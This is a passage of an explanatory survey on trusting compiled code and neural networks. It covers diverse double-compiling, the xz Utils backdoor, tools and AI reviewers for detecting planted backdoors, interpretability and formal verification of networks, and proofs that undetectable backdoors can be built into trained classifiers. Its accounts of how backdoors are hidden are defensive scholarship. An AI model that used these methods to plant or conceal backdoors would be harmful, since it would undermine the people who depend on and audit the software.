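For 25 years there was no practical way to rule out Thompson's attack, because nobody can keep comparing a large compiler's binary with its source code by hand. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a method that other people had sketched in a few sentences online. It requires another compiler, T, with no connection to the suspect compiler, A:

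```
X = A's source code, compiled by T
Y = A's source code, compiled by X
compare Y with A, byte by byte
```

X and A contain different instructions because T and A translate programs differently. But if A has no hidden code, both behave as A's source code specifies. Wheeler compares this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two good compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Likewise, X and A must produce identical output from identical input. X compiled A's source code into Y, and an earlier copy of A compiled the same source code into A, so Y and A should match exactly. If A contains Thompson's rules, Y will lack them because T never put them into X, so Y and A will not match.

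Wheeler proved that the method works and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a planted backdoor. The proof rests on several conditions:

- T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files must contain nothing that would interfere with this particular test. T may have other faults.
- T must support every language feature that A's source code uses.
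- A must always produce the same output from the same input.
- If the vendor built A with some other compiler, the tester needs that compiler's source code as well.

T can be slow and have few features, so a formally verified compiler such as CompCert would be a good candidate. An attacker would have to corrupt A and every compiler a tester might choose as T, which is much harder than corrupting one. The word "fully" in the title is still a little strong, because a match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code. Somebody has to read the source code to find out whether it is malicious.

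The method also requires that people can repeat a build exactly. Many open-source projects now try to make this possible for all their software, an effort known as reproducible builds. They remove anything that makes two builds differ, such as the date and time, so that anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the published binary. Wheeler found that compilers often failed this check for innocent reasons, such as an incomplete record of what went into the original build.

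An independent rebuild could have exposed the intrusion at SolarWinds, where attackers swapped source files during compilation. It would not expose Thompson's attack, because everyone who used the same corrupted compiler would get the same backdoored binary.

### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. In 2021 a volunteer called Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, records how an attacker took over much of his work.

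On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless change. Useful contributions followed, including one that apparently fixed a problem with reproducible builds. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, began complaining that Collin was slow and urging him to hand over the project. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time and arranged to receive OSS-Fuzz's bug reports about xz.

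Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, with most of it disguised inside test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and reviewers can't read them as they read code. The script that extracted the hidden code and built it into the library was only in the release package that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository where developers review changes. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, explain that release packages normally differ from the repository, so the extra script was not suspicious in itself. A reviewer could have read all the source code in the repository without seeing how the backdoor got into the compiled library.

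The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz on its own, but several Linux distributions modify it in a way that makes it load xz's library. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the xz backdoor while working on something else. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was giving errors. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299, and the backdoor used much of the extra time to search tables of function names in memory. Freund, who stressed that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, first suspected Debian's version of xz and then traced the problem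 to the official release. He published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after that release. Few distributions had adopted it by then, and most of those had included it only in pre-release versions.

Others had already seen memory errors in Red Hat's distributions in early March. Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix, then altered the backdoor to stop the errors. A faster backdoor might well have reached most Linux servers. The case is poor evidence of how often such attacks fail, because nobody can count undiscovered backdoors.

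### Tests with planted backdoors

Real backdoors are too rare to test detection methods on, so researchers plant their own. *ROSA* (2025) introduced a fuzzing tool for finding backdoors and the first openly available collection of backdoored programs for testing detection methods. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) built on that work in *Not In My Git Yard* with Lily, a tool that checks each new version of a program.

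Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system in response to each input. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination that is unusual for the new version and that the same input did not produce in the old one. In 2011, attackers replaced the official release of the file server vsFTPd with one that opened a command line with full control for anyone whose username contained ":)". File servers don't normally open a command line during login, and Lily detected this backdoor in every run. It also reduced the code that a person had to inspect to about a dozen lines or fewer, even when two releases differed by two million lines.

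Lily's detection rate fell to about half the backdoors when Kokkonis and colleagues simulated an attacker who had tampered with its stored test inputs. A stricter mode restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 3% for single changes and 18% for releases. The test programs did not include xz, whose backdoor would have been especially hard to trigger because it requires a secret key that a fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing.

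Language models can look for backdoors by reading code. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, gave six AI review systems 208 malicious changes to real projects, most of them written in Python. The systems caught between 42% and 79% of the attacks when each was submitted as a single change, and generally fewer when the attack was mixed with legitimate work. Wang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every change would have scored well.

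In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI models decompilers and tested whether they could find backdoors that a skilled reverse engineer could find fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.5 found one in a web server within five minutes, but on average the models reported a problem in 28% of tests on clean binaries. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives the results for individual models.

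| Test | Backdoors found | False alarms | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, single changes | 90% | 0.2% | Kokkonis and colleagues |
| Lily, whole releases | 83% | 4.3% | Kokkonis and colleagues |
| Six AI review systems, source code | 42–79% | not measured | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex at extra-high reasoning effort, binaries | 46% | 0% | Quesma |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, binaries | 49% | 17% | Quesma |

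The rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because each team planted different backdoors. The 0% is also limited evidence, since the benchmark has only 33 tasks and only some use clean binaries. None of the three teams tested human reviewers on the same backdoors. Newer models would probably find more.

When backdoors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose one change in 100,000 contains a backdoor. At Lily's rates, checking 100,000 changes would produce about 200 false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the backdoor, so roughly one alarm in 220 would be genuine. That may be acceptable if each alarm takes a few minutes to check. A model that flagged 17% of clean code would produce about 17,000 false alarms.

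The models sometimes found the malicious code but judged it legitimate. Grabowski and colleagues planted seven lines of code in dnsmasq, a network program, that ran any command arriving in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 located the function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed this was a normal feature without checking where the commands came from. One of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested described a malicious change correctly but took it for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience. AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically, but a backdoor may not break any rule of the programming language, and whether it is malicious depends on what the program's owners wanted.

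### What each way of finding a backdoor depends on

To find hidden malicious code by reading, a reviewer has to look in the right place and doubt the innocent explanation. Reading works far better when something else has already narrowed the search, as it had for the kernel developers in 2003. Lily's short reports narrow the search in a similar way.

Finding malicious code through its side effects depends on the attacker making mistakes and on someone being curious enough to investigate them. Defenders can improve their chances by measuring how their programs normally behave, but malicious code may not slow a program enough for anyone to notice.

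Comparing code with a trusted copy can expose a malicious change even if the change looks innocent, because the comparison doesn't require understanding the code. But it works only if the attacker couldn't change the trusted copy and people expect the two copies to be identical. Both conditions held for the Linux kernel in 2003. The xz package also differed from its repository, but so did other projects' packages, and the difference alone alarmed nobody. After the backdoor was discovered, Arch Linux began building that version of xz directly from the repository.

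Comparison can't find malicious code that is in the trusted copy, so much depends on who is allowed to change that copy. The kernel's approval process forced the 2003 attacker to tamper with a duplicate. In the xz project, the attacker, Jia Tan, was one of the two maintainers. Requiring a second person to approve every change would have helped only if Collin, the other maintainer, had had time to examine Jia Tan's work, and he had written in 2022 that his resources were "too limited".

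## How far does the comparison between programs and neural networks hold?

Developers don't write a neural network the way people wrote the programs discussed so far. They choose an architecture, which fixes the kind of arithmetic the network performs. An automatic training process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network does well on examples.

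Most of a network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. These outputs, called activations, change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it.

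Chris Olah compared this work to reverse engineering in a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a picture. Olah admits a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find, because it should exclude arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat" but include features that people don't understand.

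Olah's first argument is that nobody can understand a network by listing what it does with every possible picture or sentence, but programmers don't understand software that way either. A reader can follow the sorting routine, for example, without trying any of the lists it might have to sort. A network's parameters are also a complete, finite description of its behaviour on every input, though this doesn't show that anyone could read it. Olah replies that compiled operating systems are enormous too, and people often manage to understand them.

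The second argument is that variables matter more than modules. A parameter means little to someone who doesn't know which features it connects, just as the line `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but Olah calls it "terrifying" to imagine a program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables.

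### What software has and networks lack

Reverse engineers rely on knowing how programmers think. No programmer wrote the algorithms a neural network learns, but training tends to produce some of the same structures repeatedly. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) reports neurons that detect curves in every vision network Olah's team had examined. The team understood these neurons well enough to write working replacements by hand. If such regularities are common, researchers can learn to recognize them, much as reverse engineers learn the habits of programmers.

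Training also takes the place of the compiler. In one way researchers are better off than the volunteers who decompile games, since a network's developers know exactly how they trained it. But a compiler translates source code that already exists, so the volunteers know that their game once had a readable version. A network never had, in Olah's words, "anything like source code in the middle", so interpretability researchers can only hope that a readable equivalent is possible.

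A network's training objective is precise but makes a poor specification. A language model learns largely by predicting the next piece of text, and that objective doesn't define a correct answer to a medical question. Most ordinary software has no full specification either, so programs and networks differ less in this respect than it seems. Researchers have precisely stated and proved some narrow properties of networks.

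Developers divide networks into parts, but training determines what each part does, and one part may contribute to many unrelated tasks. Ordinary training has no equivalent of David Parnas's information hiding, which lets an engineer ignore most of a program while studying one module.

Researchers also lack a test for neural networks as strict as the one in matching decompilation. They usually switch off part of a network, or replace it with what their explanation predicts, and measure how much the behaviour changes. The result is a percentage, and they have to decide what counts as a pass. They can at least record every activation, change any number in the network and repeat a run as often as they like.

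### Several variables in the same place

Itay Yona, the reverse engineer whose advice Nanda recorded, works with programs that represent their inputs in easy, standard ways. For example, a program that opens a picture will store its height and width. The hard part is finding the relevant code in an enormous file. In a neural network, the representations themselves are very hard to find, and Nanda's notes call this a "big disanalogy".

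One likely reason is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Olah describes toy networks that fit five features into two dimensions. Suppose the features A to E are five directions on a flat surface, 72 degrees apart. The next layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction:

| Features present | Reading for A | For B and E | For C and D |
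|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| B and E | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 |

If only A is present, a cut-off of 0.5 identifies it correctly. But if B and E are present together, the only reading above the cut-off is for A, which is absent. The arrangement works as long as the features are rare and seldom occur together.

A register that a compiler reuses for unrelated variables holds only one of them at a time, whereas a neuron can carry parts of several features at once through superposition. Olah warned in 2023 that until researchers understand this structure, a network could always behave in ways they hadn't foreseen.

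### A network that adds numbers on a clock

The best-known claim to have completely reverse engineered a trained network is about addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours. Their network was a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It had a single layer with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input.

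The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer almost all of the other pairs correctly.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. To add a and b, it does the following:

```
1. represent a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb)
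2. combine them:  cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)
                  sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b-c))
```

The score is 1 when c is the right answer, and lower otherwise. Here w is 2πk/113, and k is the number of steps around the circle from one number to the next. One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network uses five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. For an answer that is wrong by 8, the scores, if all five circles count equally, are:

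| k | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and using it in place of the real scores made the answers slightly better. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others did not worsen its performance.

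Nanda and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm that small networks learned for modular addition, in which numbers become positions on a circle and addition becomes rotation. Other researchers have since revised that explanation. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes seemed to use another method, which averages the two numbers' positions and checks which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, pointed out that the original account described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons did the calculation. The paper explained that step for the "pizza" networks. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral.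 With this explanation, the researchers could put a limit on the layer's error without running every input.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one scheme, which combines several coarse clues to identify the answer. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of these circuits and found that supposed clock and pizza networks represent the numbers in the same way. They conclude that the clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues had defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice". *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*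 (2026) describes how two-layer networks get from the start of training to the finished algorithm.

The 2023 formula still predicts the original network's output well. But the explanation of how networks like it produce that output changed almost three years after the claim of completeness, even though the task has only 113 possible answers. Different mechanisms can produce nearly the same output, so a good fit wasn't enough to identify which one the networks used.

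### Recovering programs from transformers

Reverse engineering a transformer is much easier when a compiler produced it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that translates short programs in a language called RASP into a transformer's parameters. The resulting network has source code, and anyone studying the network knows which compiler produced it.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them into transformers with Tracr, and trained another network to translate the transformers' parameters back into programs. In a test on 1,000 new programs, 26% of the translations were identical to the original and 73% behaved the same way. But the decompiler was about 1,000 times larger than the networks it could decompile. Compiled parameters are also mostly zeros in regular patterns, while trained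 parameters are dense and irregular. *Tracr*, the paper that introduced the compiler, says that people will probably never compile full language models this way.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote each network as an equivalent program, which could be very long. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed everything that made little difference to the output, which left three lines for this network. The short program counts how often each character occurs and picks the character with the highest count.

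Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. By that standard, a game decompilation project would accept a function that gave the wrong output for one input in ten. They trained the networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. Among the tasks where a network could handle the longer inputs, the method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and for nine of the 14 simple artificial languages. It failed on every network that couldn't handle longer inputs, probably because those networks hadn't learned a simple rule.

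### Networks trained to be legible

Some researchers change the training to make the resulting network easier to understand, rather than trying to interpret a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most parameters to be exactly zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

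They trained these networks on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

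Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists, because the extra text would lower the average. The network did fail on them, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a fault that they hadn't yet observed is stronger evidence for their explanation than a good fit to known behaviour.

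These circuits still took about a day's work each, even though the researchers had picked them because they looked simple. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists both the extra computing power and the size limit as problems.

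Most individual parameters are hard to explain briefly, even in a sparse network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set parameters to zero one at a time and had a language model write a rule describing when each one mattered. On new text, the rules were reliable for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero parameters in two sparse networks, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. These rules describe when a parameter matters without explaining what it does.

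Other designs sacrifice less but usually make less of the network legible. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. As a result, most neurons respond to a single kind of input, and making the network moderately wider offsets the loss of ability. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that makes discrete choices, so that software can extract readable programs from it. However, they tested it on algorithmic tasks rather than ordinary language.

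The largest legible network of this group is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, inserted a layer of concepts just before the output. They labeled the training text with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unnamed remainder. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments, the penalty for adding the layer didn't grow with model size.

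This is much closer to a practical language model than anything Gao and colleagues trained, but the concept layer contains only 4% of the parameters. It can show that a concept contributed to an answer, but not how the rest of the network computed the concept's relevance. This is like naming only the variables in the last few lines of a very long program.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

Olah treats the differences as matters of degree. He suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, but thinks there is a wide range of difficulty between trivial and impossible. Malware analysts also work without names, specifications or help from the author, and they rarely need to understand a whole program. Superposition makes variables harder to find, but researchers can reduce it through sparse training. Gao and colleagues think it may be possible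 to build a series of legible networks up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

On the other reading, the software successes depended on conditions that neural networks lack. The volunteers who decompiled games knew that source code had once existed, knew the compiler and had an exact test for their work, and the seL4 team could change its kernel to suit the proof. Thurnherr and Riesen's success with compiled transformers fits this reading, because those transformers did have source code and a compiler. Gao and colleagues also concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

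The evidence supports the first reading for small networks that have learned a simple rule. Huang and colleagues could shrink 16 million lines to three because three lines are enough to count characters. They doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, since its training data is so varied, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Much of what a language model learns is separate facts, such as the capitals of countries, which a program would have to list because no rule generates them. A complete program for such a model would therefore probably be very long, even if every line were readable.

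## What has been proved about neural networks themselves?

A proof about a neural network doesn't have to explain how the network works, just as Astrée's proof about Airbus's flight-control software didn't explain how the software worked. Since about 2017, researchers have built tools like Astrée for neural networks. These tools can now prove narrow properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but language models have been much harder to verify.

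### Proving a limit on a network's output

A property of a network usually has a precondition and a postcondition, like those Tony Hoare used for programs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write it as "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network. P typically sets a range for each input, and Q limits the outputs.

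For example, a network with three units might take an input x, from 0 to 2, that measures how fast a car is approaching an obstacle. A positive output means "brake", and an engineer wants to prove that the output is positive for every x in this range.

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x - 1)
output = a - b + 0.5
```

The simplest method is to pass intervals through the network, as Astrée does with a program's variables:

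| Range of x | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The first row doesn't prove the property, because it allows a negative output. But an output of −0.5 is impossible, since it would require a to be 0 and b to be 1 for the same x, and a is 0 only when x is 0, while b is 1 only when x is 2. Splitting the range of x at 1, where b switches on, removes this false alarm, and the last two rows together prove the property.

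Splitting soon produces too many cases to check. Each unit that might be on or off can double the number, so 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Over the whole range, a equals x, and b is never above the straight line x/2, which it meets at both ends. The output is therefore at least x − x/2 + 0.5 = x/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. This proves the property without splitting the range. The leading tools calculate lines like these for every unit and split the range only when the lines are too loose to prove the property.

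### From aircraft to image classifiers

The oldest standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 units. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote rules for the networks. One rule is that a network must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

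The rules and networks together give 186 properties to check. When Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced the test in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, at an annual competition for verification tools, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

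Few networks come with rules written by engineers, so most researchers check robustness, which means that a small change to an input doesn't change the answer. For example, they might check that a network gives a picture the same label as long as no pixel's colour values change by more than 1/255 of their range. Researchers can check this without defining what a cat looks like, but the result applies only to pictures almost identical to the ones they chose. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody has a precise mathematical description of all the inputs a network will receive in use.

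The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. That part had 24 sets of problems, compared with 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Some of the 2026 sets were:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems the winner settled |
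|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| An image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Almost a third of the problems came from the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. Judging by the table, transformers also seem harder to verify than much larger networks of older designs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the organizers of the transformer set had removed the easy problems and allowed 100 seconds for each, while the VGG-16 problems averaged 20 minutes. One competitor reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal when a tool wrongly reports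 success.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for robustness, much as the seL4 team designed its kernel for proof, but the network becomes less accurate. One such network labels 84% of a set of small pictures correctly, and for 66% a tool could prove that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the correct answer. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57% correctly, with a proof for 35%.

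A proof may cover only a small part of a system, as the sentence classifiers show. One of their tasks is to recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a machine. For each sentence, researchers wrote variations, used a language model to turn each variation into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. They then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, which held for 418 of the 1,080 boxes. Even for those boxes, the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. A counterexample can also mislead, because it may not correspond to any sentence.

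Verification tools can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the competition's fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Unlike Isabelle or Rocq, these tools generally don't produce a proof that a small separate program can check, though the organizers hope to require one eventually. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors and solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Two researchers created it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

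A further weakness is that many tools verify a version of the network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round their results, so the network may behave differently when it runs. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

For language models, the results are weaker still. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word when the numbers representing its input change very slightly. At one size of change, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. The researchers had doubled their estimate of the possible error as a safety margin, because a smaller margin had produced some wrong certificates. They then found no violations by sampling, but relying on such checks makes the result closer to careful testing than to proof.

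### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Robustness proofs usually cover only inputs close to a given one. A proof of a network's accuracy across all inputs is more useful, but the obvious way to produce one is to run the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network could shorten such a proof.

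Researchers trained 151 small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible sequences, which is few enough to check every one. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

They then found that the single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by 3.4. If the largest number is 57 and the other three are at least five lower, 57 gets more than 99% of the attention. If the other three are all 56, 57 gets only about 53%, which leaves much less room for error.

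Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program, given the parameters of any network of this design, returns a number no higher than that network's true accuracy. The calculation is a run of the program on one network, and the length of the run is a good measure of the length of the proof.

One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the network is right on a sequence, it is enough to check related sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. This leaves at most 64^3 (about 262,000) combinations of values to consider, instead of 17 million sequences.

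Shorter proofs avoid checking even these combinations. They take the worst effect that the last number could have and the worst effect that the other numbers could have, and assume that both happen together. No real sequence may combine the two, just as no value of x made a equal 0 and b equal 1 in the braking network. The guarantee therefore gets weaker:

| Method | Calculation steps (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
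|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism, worst cases taken separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A simplified part of the network, with a crude limit on its error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

A small amount of understanding made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by another 25 points.

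The main obstacle was the small parts of the calculation that the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Removing those parts may hardly affect a network's answers, so researchers can ignore them in an ordinary interpretability experiment. A proof has to cover the worst possible way they could combine. Suppose a network contains 100 unexplained terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The size of their total will typically be about 1, but the worst case is 10. In the transformers, one such worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. The problem is likely to get worse with more layers, because each layer can amplify the errors of the one before.

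The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can also be used to test an explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, although the relationship was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The test is stricter than the usual experiments on parts of a network.

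Researchers have since written compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (the clock arithmetic described earlier) and related algebraic tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs by hand as the main bottleneck. It suggests deriving them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the first one's activations into features. That might save some labour, but whatever the crosscoder failed to capture would still count as noise. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the noise instead of its worst case. The result would no longer be a guarantee, and it would be least reliable if someone had deliberately brought about an unusual case.

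### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a network can build in a way to change its decisions later. In their main example, a bank hires a company to train a network that decides whether to approve loans. The network performs well, but the company can turn any refusal into an approval by making tiny changes to the application.

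Their first construction works for any classifier. The company secretly adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can then trigger the backdoor by hiding a signature in slight changes to an input. As with the xz backdoor, someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers it. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. However, a bank that could inspect the network's parameters might notice the added check.

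In the second construction, the bank may inspect everything, including the parameters and the training data. This version applies to a particular kind of network, whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed while training adjusts the last layer. The network computes:

```
score = w1 cos(g1·x + b1) + w2 cos(g2·x + b2) + ...
```

A positive score means approval. The application is x, the g's are lists of random numbers, and `g1·x` means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The company chooses a secret change s and picks the g's so that adding s to x moves each cosine by almost exactly half a cycle. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ), every term changes sign, and so does the score.

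The tampered g's look random to anyone who doesn't know s. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient test for telling tampered g's from honest ones could be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Repeating the training wouldn't reveal the tampering either, because the company trained the last layer honestly, so the same random numbers would produce the same backdoored network.

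The result also means that no tool can quickly prove that honest networks of this kind resist small changes to their inputs. Such a tool would fail on the backdoored networks and so distinguish them from honest ones, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem doesn't show that the backdoor is undetectable in a network whose layers are all trained, as in a language model. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis, Amin Karbasi and colleagues extended the full-access result to more general networks, but only if the developer first scrambles the network with a cryptographic technique far too slow for practical use.

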